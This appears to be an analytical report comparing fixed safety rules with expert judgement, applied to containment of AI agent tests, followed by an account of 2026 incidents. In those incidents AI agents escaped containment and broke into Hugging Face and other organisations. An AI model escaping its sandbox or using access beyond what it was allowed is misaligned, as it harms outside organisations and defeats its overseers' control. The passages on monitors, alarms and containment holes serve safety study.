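*Working to rule or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) draws on research since 1986 to describe two opposing views of workplace safety rules. In the top-down view, rules are fixed limits that managers impose on workers, and breaking them is bad behaviour to be suppressed. In the bottom-up view, workers are the experts who develop rules from experience, and skill is largely the ability to adapt those rules to the situation.

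*Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues, 2022) sets out the strengths and weaknesses of the top-down and bottom-up views of rules. The top-down view suits newcomers, who have no experience to draw on, and outsiders can check a written rule more easily than an unwritten habit. But its supporters tend to treat a rule as finished once they have written it, and when it doesn't fit they add another. Supporters of the bottom-up view are right that no rule covers every case, but their approach leaves people outside the team unable to see what the real rules are, or to tell whether a departure from a rule is skilled or mistaken.

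The same researchers looked for both views in a Dutch air force squadron with 55 staff and about 30 aircraft. They interviewed 12 people and collected 33 situations in which goals such as safety, productivity and compliance conflicted. In 22 of these, staff had invented their own routine. For example, requesting land for an exercise took at least two weeks of paperwork, so they put everything the authorities needed on a single page. Some of the routines broke rules. Staff passed them on informally, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had tested them for new risks.

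The researchers studied only one squadron, which they chose because it seemed good at improvising, and they relied on their own ratings of whether each routine helped. But the case shows how both views can be right about the same people, because the routines solved real problems and nobody outside the unit could tell whether they were safe. Similarly, an engineer's shortcut for containment checks could work well for a year and then fail with a more capable agent, without her managers ever knowing it existed.

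### How much a rule leaves open

Rules also differ in how much judgement they require. In *Safety regulation*, Hale, Borys and Adams distinguish between rules that specify goals, processes and actions. The table applies this distinction to the engineer's test.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the engineer still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | No agent may reach a computer outside the test | How to contain the agent, and how to tell whether she has succeeded |
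| Process | Assess the containment with a reviewer before each test and close any holes | Which holes to look for, and how to close them |
| Action | Block every connection except those on the approved list | Almost nothing |

Action rules specify what staff must do, so an auditor can check that staff followed them without waiting to see whether an agent escapes. But a company needs many action rules to cover what one goal covers, and action rules have more exceptions. Following one in the wrong circumstances may even be dangerous.

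Hale and colleagues expect action rules to be most attractive when people have little time to decide, or when many people need to predict each other's behaviour, as drivers do when they keep to one side of the road. In situations that nobody foresaw, people need expertise instead. People given only a goal need time, motivation, competence and authority to turn it into safe behaviour. At ten in the evening before a launch, the engineer may have the competence and authority but little time or motivation.

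These are generalisations from earlier studies, in a paper that grew out of a report on the burden of regulation for the Mercatus Center, an American research centre. Hale and colleagues found few studies comparing good and bad regulation. One, on electric utilities, found that flexible environmental rules based on outcomes helped productivity, while inflexible rules about actions harmed it. This is evidence about cost and provides little information about accidents.

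### When experience can be trusted

Whether a company should give the engineer a goal or an action rule depends partly on how good her judgement is. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when experts' hunches deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuition, while Klein had studied experts he admired, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about many things but found that they mostly agreed.

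They concluded that skilled intuition requires two conditions:

- Regular cues. The situation must offer signs that are reliably connected to what happens next. A burning building probably gives some indication that it is about to collapse, but public information offers almost no clue to the future price of a single share.
- A chance to learn them. People need long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

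Nurses in a unit for newborn babies met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers asked them about particular cases, they identified signs the medical literature had not yet described. A rule based on the textbooks of the time would have missed some of those signs.

The engineer learns quickly whether her code runs, but she gets almost no feedback on whether her containment is sound, because most leaks do no harm. The feedback she does get can mislead her. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm his hunches, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients and made the hunches come true. Similarly, if the engineer skips a check because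 the containment feels sound and nothing goes wrong that night, she can mistake this for evidence that she was right.

An engineer can't rely on her confidence to warn her when her judgement is unreliable. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he remained just as sure about each new candidate. Professionals can also be skilled at one part of a job and poor at another without noticing the difference. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. An engineer who is usually right about why an agent failed a task may be no better than a newcomer at predicting whether it will find a way out, but her colleagues will probably trust her on both.

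The experts Klein had studied seemed less prone to overconfidence. Structural engineers, for instance, tend to refuse questions outside their own field. Kahneman and Klein thought these experts might be less overconfident partly because they faced direct personal risks, which favours personal responsibility.

### Why simple formulas often win

A fixed rule can beat an expert even with less information. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with mechanical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the people were more accurate in only 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 65.

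Their main explanation is that fixed rules are consistent. People who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. In one study, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how they weighed the test scores. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

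An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 7 of the company's 10 monthly leaks occur in tests that use a new network tool, and that 38 of the 190 harmless tests also use it. A rule that sends every test using the tool for review leads to 45 reviews, which include 7 leaks. Now suppose an engineer knows that the tool is a warning sign but acts on it only 80% of the time, and otherwise picks tests at random at the same overall rate. She also sends about 45 tests for review, but they include only 6 leaks.

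Kahneman and Klein think formulas do much better than people in two situations. In one, the cues are so weak that people struggle to find them and use them consistently. In the other, everything is so predictable that the main danger is a lapse of attention, as with automatic trains at airports. Judgement is most likely to work well between these extremes, where the cues are good but the cases vary.

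For a formula to work, its designers need to know which factors matter, measure the outcome reliably, and have many similar cases. Conditions must also change slowly enough that the formula doesn't soon become obsolete. A formula for predicting which agents will escape probably wouldn't meet that last requirement, because each new model may find holes that earlier ones missed. A rule that holds every live test for review avoids this problem because it doesn't try to predict which tests are dangerous, but it also delays the harmless ones.

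### What it costs to write a rule

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the effort that two kinds of law require. Legislators settle what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit, while a standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, leaves a court to decide afterwards what was reasonable. Rules usually take more effort to write, because somebody has to think through the cases beforehand. Standards usually take more effort to use, because people have to work out what they mean each time. Rules therefore suit decisions that come up often in similar form.

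Suppose a rule takes W more hours to write than a standard, and each decision takes r hours under the rule and s hours under the standard. Over n decisions, the rule saves time if n × (s − r) > W.

Suppose a company's containment rule takes 56 hours longer to write than an instruction to "take reasonable care". Applying the rule takes half an hour per test, while deciding what reasonable care requires takes four hours of discussion. The rule makes up for the extra writing time after 16 tests, which is less than three days at 200 tests a month. A similar rule for releasing the company's most dangerous models, used three times a year, would take more than five years to do so and would probably be out of date by then.

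The rule will sometimes be wrong. If it needlessly holds up one test in ten, and each mistake wastes 20 hours, it wastes an average of two hours per test. The saving then falls from 3.5 hours per test to 1.5, and it takes 38 tests to recover the time spent on the rule. This company still runs that many in less than a week.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as the law intends when its content is set before they act. If the engineer learns only after an escape that her manager expected a network scan, his expectation can't have influenced what she did that night.

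He also treats when a law gets its content and how detailed it is as separate questions. Fixed rules therefore need not be crude, which is a common complaint about them. A company can write a rule in advance that still distinguishes between cases, for instance by exempting agents that can only read a saved copy of the web. The extra detail takes more work to write and apply, so it makes most sense where the exempted tests are common.

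### Rules that pile up

Kaplow's comparison covers one rule at a time, but an engineer has to follow all of them at once. Safety researchers use "safety clutter" to mean procedures, documents and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but don't make the work safer. Clutter takes time away from useful precautions and encourages cynicism.

AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) describes a study of building work that found two forms of pure clutter. Some practices rested on false assumptions, such as the belief that the overall rate of recordable injuries is a reliable guide to the risk of serious ones. Others no longer served their purpose, such as a generic policy, still in force, that one safety coordinator said "does not match what we actually do now".

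The study also found that clutter accumulates partly because companies can easily add a requirement, especially after an accident, but find it hard to remove one. They often responded to a serious event with a blanket requirement that also covered work where the risk didn't exist. Hale and colleagues suggest that government regulation grows for a similar reason, since regulators are more likely to be blamed for failing to prevent a new problem than for controlling an old one too strictly.

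Suppose the engineer's company has six incidents a year and adds a half-hour step to every test after each one. After two years, each test takes six hours longer, which adds up to 1,200 hours a month for the company's 200 monthly tests. Each step may have seemed minor when a manager proposed it. The company could limit this by giving every new rule an expiry date and renewing it only if the danger still exists. But managers in a hurry would gladly let a useful rule lapse, so someone without a stake in the launch should decide on renewals.

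Alarms can become clutter too. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of leaks and 10% of harmless tests. If ten of 200 tests a month leak, it raises 28 alarms, nine of them real. If the company improves its containment until only one test in 200 leaks, the monitor still raises about 21 alarms a month, but only about one in 23 is real. Better containment may therefore lead engineers to dismiss alarms without reading them. Engineers may also take the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong, since Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

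### Why rules need willing people

The same rule can work well in one team and badly in another. Suppose two teams use the same ten-point containment checklist, but one wrote it with its reviewers and the other received it by email from head office. Hale and colleagues report that people who have rules imposed on them tend to follow the letter and not the spirit, if they comply at all. Professionals such as doctors and pilots are especially resistant, because they think the rule's author knew the work only superficially. So members of the second team might tick all ten boxes after the test has started.

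The checklist may therefore work better in a trial with volunteers than it will once the company makes it compulsory. The volunteers probably already care more about containment, and they chose to use the list. This is a reason to involve the other teams in adapting the list before requiring it, though a compulsory list may still be useful.

If a rule seems impractical, supervisors may help workers to bend it. Hale and colleagues cite research suggesting that managers break rules as often as the people they manage. Software that enforces the rule prevents some of this, but it can't make the reviewer read the plan. Somebody also still has to notice when the rule no longer fits the work.

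Hale and Borys therefore centre their own proposal on monitoring and adapting rules. The people who follow a rule help to write it and, more importantly, keep it up to date. They regularly discuss it with their immediate supervisors and, through them, with technical, safety and legal experts. The cycle that Hale and colleagues describe also includes scrapping bad or superfluous rules. Hale and Borys offered their framework for testing in the field, so the design is reasonable but not yet proven.

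The engineer's company should not let her waive a rule at midnight, even if the rule can be adapted. It could let anyone be more careful than the rule requires, but require a second person's agreement to be less careful. If she thinks the check is pointless for her kind of test, she would wait that night and propose an exemption in the morning. The company would then learn what she knows without relying on her judgement when she most wants to start the test.

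The rule can help the culture in return. A junior colleague who sees an unchecked test running may hesitate to tell the engineer that he thinks she's being reckless, but he can more easily tell her that the test has no signature.

### Four questions to ask about a decision

This evidence suggests four questions for a company deciding whether to use a fixed rule. Does the decision come up often, in a similar form? Is feedback quick and clear? Can the company undo the harm from a bad decision? Does the person deciding suffer that harm?

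Frequency mainly affects whether a rule is worth writing. The other questions are how far the company can trust judgement and how much a mistake matters. Suppose engineers choose 40 of the month's 200 tests for review and catch nine leaks, while a rule that covers every test would catch all ten. The rule adds 160 checks at $5,000 each, or $800,000 a month, and catches one more leak. If agents use one leak in ten, the rule prevents one escape every ten months on average, so it is worth its cost if an escape does more than $8 million of damage. If an escape does $20 million of damage, the rule prevents an average of $2 million of damage a month, assuming the extra checks don't make the reviewers careless. Judgement is far cheaper when the fault is one that someone can repair in an afternoon.

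The table applies the questions to three decisions in an AI company.

| Question | Answer that favours a rule | Routine code change | Internet access for an agent test | Release of a model with dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it frequent and similar each time? | Yes | Yes | Yes, though agents change | No |
| Is feedback quick and clear? | No | Yes, often within hours | No | Rarely |
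| Can the company undo the harm? | No | Usually | Often not | Often not |
| Does the decider bear the harm? | No | Partly, if she is on call | Very little | Very little |
| What suits it best | | Automatic tests, then her judgement | A fixed rule and an independent check | Fixed evidence and deciders, with judgement inside those limits |

Routine code changes are frequent enough to justify some rules, and software can apply those rules easily by running the same tests on every change. Beyond those tests, the engineer's judgement is probably good, because she soon finds out when she's wrong and can restore the old version. If too many changes fail, an error budget can slow the whole team. Requiring a committee to approve each change would mostly add procedure without making the changes safer. However, a change that alters the containment should be treated like the agent tests, even if it is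 small and looks routine.

Internet access for an agent test is the clearest case for a fixed rule, since all four answers favour one. The company makes this decision 200 times a month, so a good rule is worth the effort of writing and improving. The engineer's knowledge still matters, but she can best use it in the plan she gives the reviewer and in suggesting changes to the rule.

Deciding whether to release a dangerous model is a harder case, because neither a detailed rule nor executives' judgement suits it well. The decision is too rare and varied for a detailed action rule, and there may be no earlier case that resembles it. But executives' judgement doesn't meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Executives make few such decisions, may wait months to learn whether one was wrong, and can't recall a model once outsiders have copied it. So the company can't safely rely on its most experienced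 people instead of a rule.

It can still write process rules. Before anyone knows the results, it can decide which tests the model must undergo, which results would stop the release, and who decides, including at least one person the product's managers can't overrule. Those people then have to use judgement on anything the tests didn't cover.

Kahneman and Klein both favour a method called a premortem. The team describes its plan and then imagines that the plan has ended in disaster. Everyone spends two minutes writing down why it failed, and then each person gives a reason, starting with the leader. This gives staff who have kept quiet about a doubt a reason to mention it. A company could require a premortem before every release, but it would gain little if its leaders had already promised customers a launch date.

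## Whether AI companies meet the conditions

Real AI companies have rivals, launch dates and staff who own shares, so they may be less free than the engineer's invented company to adopt whichever rule the arithmetic supports. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing escaped their containment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Resignations, dismissals, lawsuits and new safeguards followed, and these give some evidence on whether AI companies reward care, let staff speak, learn of failures in time and accept outside checks.

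### A record without a comparison group

Much of this evidence comes from companies describing their own conduct, from people who resigned or lost their jobs, and from officials who are suing. People who leave are probably more worried than those who stay, and employees who think their company is careful have little reason to write about it. But those who stay could lose their salaries and friends by speaking out, so their silence isn't good evidence that they are satisfied.

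Nobody has compared a careful AI company with a similar careless one. The founders of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, left OpenAI in 2021 to build a more "safety-focused" company, but Anthropic also had agents break into outside systems during tests. That doesn't show that its culture made no difference, because companies' incident counts can't be compared without knowing how many tests each ran. A company with 80 incidents in 400,000 tests would have one fifth the incident rate of a company with three in 3,000. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will also find more incidents than one that doesn't.

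### What companies reward

Careful people can influence a team only if they are in it. A Bloomberg column that Mint carried in 2026 gives a rough count of people who work full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies wouldn't provide figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 such people among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%.

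If those 373 were spread evenly, about 30% of ten-person teams would include one. If Glass.ai missed as many people as it found, half the teams would. The count could be too low or too high, because the search probably missed some staff but also included people on temporary contracts and outsiders who had reported bugs for a reward.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but again declined to give their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that the figure of 119 for its own safety staff was a material understatement. If that is right, it should help caution spread, since engineers are more likely to copy someone at the next desk than someone in another department. But it also makes the claim hard to check, because an outsider can't tell from a staff list whether anyone on those teams is working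 on safety.

Money and computing power are easier to measure than attitudes. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team for controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Within a year it had dissolved the team, and both its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). The article names eight other researchers who left OpenAI around that time, including a co-founder.

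Others who later left OpenAI and Anthropic made similar complaints. Zoe Hitzig, a research scientist who left OpenAI in early 2026, warned that the company was designing its models to hold users' attention at the expense of their welfare. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic until February 2026, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions". His account suggests that even staff who share cautious values may not act on them when the company is in a hurry.

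Staff shares can also give employees a reason to stay silent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The amount he risked was about a hundred times the $20,000 that the engineer in the earlier team bonus example stood to lose by admitting that her agent had broken into a server.

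Shares also affect ordinary decisions. Suppose the engineer owns $2 million in shares, and a containment check has a 1 in 50 chance of delaying a launch, which would lower the company's value by 1%. On average, the check costs her $400. If an escape would lower the company's value by 10%, and the check removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of one, it saves her only $200. With other numbers the check could be worth it to her, but she would still be weighing the company's losses, and harm to strangers would count only if it lowered the share price. Kokotajlo's is also a single case, so it doesn't show how much a typical engineer owns.

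### A rule-writer who blames culture

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the preparedness framework (the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He explained his resignation in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" (summarised in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). His account is especially useful because he helped write the rules yet thinks they are not the main problem. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes him as writing "We need to talk about culture" after saying that people should look deeper than specific rules or new laws.

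Robinson mainly criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards when they appear. An error budget works in much the same way and suits failures that are small, frequent and easy to repair. He thinks an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any single nuclear meltdown. If he is right, the company could not learn from it and try again.

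The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, defend releasing AI widely by comparing it to cars. They say people made driving safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, without stopping anyone from driving. But cars crash one at a time, and each crash leaves almost everyone alive to improve the next car. Altman and Pachocki's comparison and Robinson's depend on different beliefs about how bad the worst AI failure could be. Someone who shares Robinson's belief would reject trial and error even in a company with an excellent culture.

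Robinson wants AI companies to instead copy nuclear power stations and busy airports, which plan slowly and back up each safeguard with others so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Managers would have to put most of that into procedures, so his proposal isn't purely cultural. He seems to argue that a company rushing from launch to launch won't write such procedures or keep to them. This is close to the earlier argument that most rules need culture to work.

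An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models "when we need to slow down". Some evidence supports this. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month. OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model often ignored instructions. The pause followed a series of incidents, so it fits Robinson's complaint that OpenAI reacts to problems after they emerge. The cancelled release is better evidence for the spokesperson's claim, because OpenAI gave up a product before the public had it.

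Robinson felt he should have stayed and fought for fundamental change but thought this was nearly impossible because the company moved so fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. If he was right, even a senior safety employee lacked the standing to make others copy him, and his departure leaves one fewer person to try.

### A month of speaking out

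Staff at AI companies became much more willing to voice their fears in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, publicly called him "correct" and added that "AI could kill all humans", according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Within days, OpenAI researchers were posting similar warnings. A petition called "Pacing the Frontier" gathered 394 signatures from OpenAI employees.

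Four years earlier, an engineer in a large company's AI laboratory had found that mentioning such risks over lunch was a faux pas. The change looks like Granovetter's model, in which each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. But everyone had also heard about the attack on Hugging Face. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own call for the industry to slow down, which must have made it safer for his staff to agree. Many people could have spoken up for these reasons without influencing each other.

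Speaking about extinction is also different from working carefully. An engineer can sign a petition and skip a containment check on the same day. The petition shows that hundreds of people at OpenAI were willing to sign their names to a concern, which is one thing a good safety culture needs, but it doesn't show how they ran their tests.

Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought the company deserved some credit for its openness. He wrote on 11 September that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI had dismissed him by 1 October, which is why the post appears in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

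### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Korbak together with Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who also worked on safety. It said that they had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. The three gave their side in an open letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking to the press and said they had acted within their jobs and the norms of the time:

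- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was investigating the Hugging Face attack. He says he tried to follow OpenAI's policies, which it was still developing as the investigation went on.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable. He says senior people at OpenAI supported this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
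- Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email because the company had failed to remove access she no longer needed, and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. In the statement, carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes". Later that month, press reports said security staff investigating a leak had found disappearing messages on the researchers' personal phones. OpenAI spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no public details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

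Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company has good reasons to keep personnel matters private and to guard the secrets of a powerful model, since a thief could misuse them. But OpenAI may also have punished people for being too open with an outside evaluator. Korbak says managers told him he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels".

OpenAI's promise to forgive good-faith mistakes is a promise of just culture. Dekker's work suggests that the difficulty lies in who decides what counts as good faith. If impartial colleagues had taken part in the decision and the three could have appealed, staff would have had some reason to trust the result even without seeing the evidence. The three say that one of the allegations now circulating was never put to them, so they had no chance to answer it.

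Colleagues may become more cautious about speaking whether or not the dismissals were fair. Suppose the engineer wants to ask an outside evaluator about a hole in her containment but doesn't know whether she is allowed to. She may not ask if a mistake could end her career. Wang feared that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", but no one has measured whether this happened.

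The researchers wrote their letter to defend an open culture, but they also asked OpenAI for clearer rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would protect the culture by letting the engineer know which conversations can't get her dismissed.

### What the law protects

Ordinary American whistleblower law protects people who report that their employer has broken the law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Whistleblower law gave them little help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The engineer would have the same problem if she reported weak containment before an agent escaped.

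California added protections for AI whistleblowers in a 2025 safety law. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who reads only the headline about the law may wrongly think it protects her.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report, among other things, a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

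Even a good law requires an employee who alleges retaliation to prove part of the case. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that her departure had nothing to do with the objection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection for whistleblowers, argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. For the same reason, nobody outside the company can rule out OpenAI's explanation, and the executive's colleagues will decide for themselves why she was dismissed.

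### Hearing about it from the victim

People can't learn to judge danger without quick and clear feedback. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face contacted it days later. The attack had lasted about two and a half days. California sued OpenAI over it in November 2026, and the state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had left their testing environment.

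These are allegations, not findings, and the right remedy depends on whether staff saw the signs. If they did and carried on because nothing bad had happened, the case resembles that of the damaged O-rings on the space shuttle, and a better culture might have helped. If nobody saw them, OpenAI needed better monitoring first, because even the most conscientious engineer could not have acted on signs that nobody had noticed.

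Anthropic's feedback was slower in at least one case. At the end of July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. At the invented company's rate of 200 tests a month, a setup mistake that lasted from the end of April to the end of July would affect about 600 tests, and every engineer who ran one would have thought the containment worked.

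Outsiders also sometimes learn of incidents late. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health statistics site in June. In September the Australian prime minister said the company had taken "way too long to inform the Government" (Global News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three advocates for whistleblowers, says OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

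California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The number depends on what he counts. But if it is even roughly right, containment failures are more common than in the example of the engineer, who waited 42 years on average for her first escape. Eighty incidents would be enough to show a company which kinds of test go wrong and which teams run them. But those teams would have to hear about each incident soon enough to remember what they did.

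### What changed afterwards

OpenAI said it had introduced a monitoring system to catch misbehaving agents sooner, required engineers to use tougher safeguards in tests, and begun sharing more information about cases where its models act badly, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. It also promised more isolated environments for testing. Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators check whether it keeps its safety commitments. The table sorts these and other changes by kind and lists who could undo each one.

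| Kind of change | Examples | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | OpenAI shares more about its models' bad behaviour | OpenAI |
| Incentives | California sues OpenAI for penalties and profits | A court, or the state by settling |
| Rules | OpenAI requires tougher safeguards and more isolation in agent tests | OpenAI |
| Independent checks | Outside assessors work inside OpenAI | OpenAI, once the agreements end |
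| Independent checks | California sets rules for auditors of AI products | California's lawmakers |

The rules for agent tests are the most promising of these for the engineer. A decision about internet access suits a fixed rule on all four questions in the previous section, and a company can build much of the rule into its software. It is harder to say how well the new safeguards work, because OpenAI is the main source of information about them. OpenAI could publish how many planted holes its engineers and monitors miss each month, which would be much better evidence than a list of improvements.

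OpenAI's list doesn't mention pay or promotion. An engineer there may now have to use a safer test environment but still see promotions go to those who launch the most products. The new pressure on incentives came mainly from outside the company. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

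Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also pointed to civil and criminal liability when he rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. Lawsuits can make a company careful about harms it could afford to pay for, but not about a disaster whose damages would exceed everything it owns. They are also slow. California filed its suit four months after the attack, and the engineer may have run hundreds of tests before a court decides whether her employer was careless.

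### Assessors with a list of approved names

Outside evaluators had some access to OpenAI before these agreements. After the Hugging Face attack, three researchers investigated on site over six days in total. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they judged the agents much less reliable than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes these limits, but the magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral critic.

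In September Altman endorsed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, or roughly 500 working days in total. OpenAI said that, depending on the evaluation, assessors get access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible.

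Assessors still have less access than employees. Apollo's assessors may talk freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Boise State Public Radio reports both positions in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

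The list of approved staff matters most for the people an assessor doesn't know to ask for. Suppose the engineer is the only person who has noticed a hole in the containment, and she is not on the list. She can't tell the assessor in confidence, because the assessor would have to involve the company she is worried about. At Boeing, concerns about MCAS stayed inside the company when an employee working on the regulator's behalf did not pass them on. An approved list could make it easier for concerns to stay inside an AI company too.

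Apollo's terms for publishing are better. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything an employee says that it can't confirm independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but insists that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

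An honest report won't stop a dangerous test by itself. Barkett and colleagues wanted a safety organisation that can delay or halt a release, which is a much stronger power than publishing findings. Publishing would be more powerful if OpenAI said in advance which findings would make the company stop.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

In November OpenAI granted less access than its chief executive had endorsed in September. It also promised a fifth of its computing power to a team that lasted less than a year. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor.

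Anthropic's change is the clearest example because its pledge was the kind of rule that supporters of rules recommend. It was fixed, covered a rare and dangerous decision, and was written before anyone was waiting for the result. But the company could change its own rule, and competition gave it a reason to. One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let less careful ones overtake it. That argument also strengthens the case for a rule that binds all the companies at once.

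Outsiders could see Anthropic drop its written pledge, which was one advantage the pledge had over a shared understanding among staff. If the company's researchers had only gradually become less willing to pause, outsiders might not have noticed.

By the end of 2026, American companies still faced few binding federal rules of this kind. In September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House that includes a commitment to outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan was reworking a bill in the House of Representatives that would expand safety incident reporting and require audits when companies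 use AI to help build new models. Her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.
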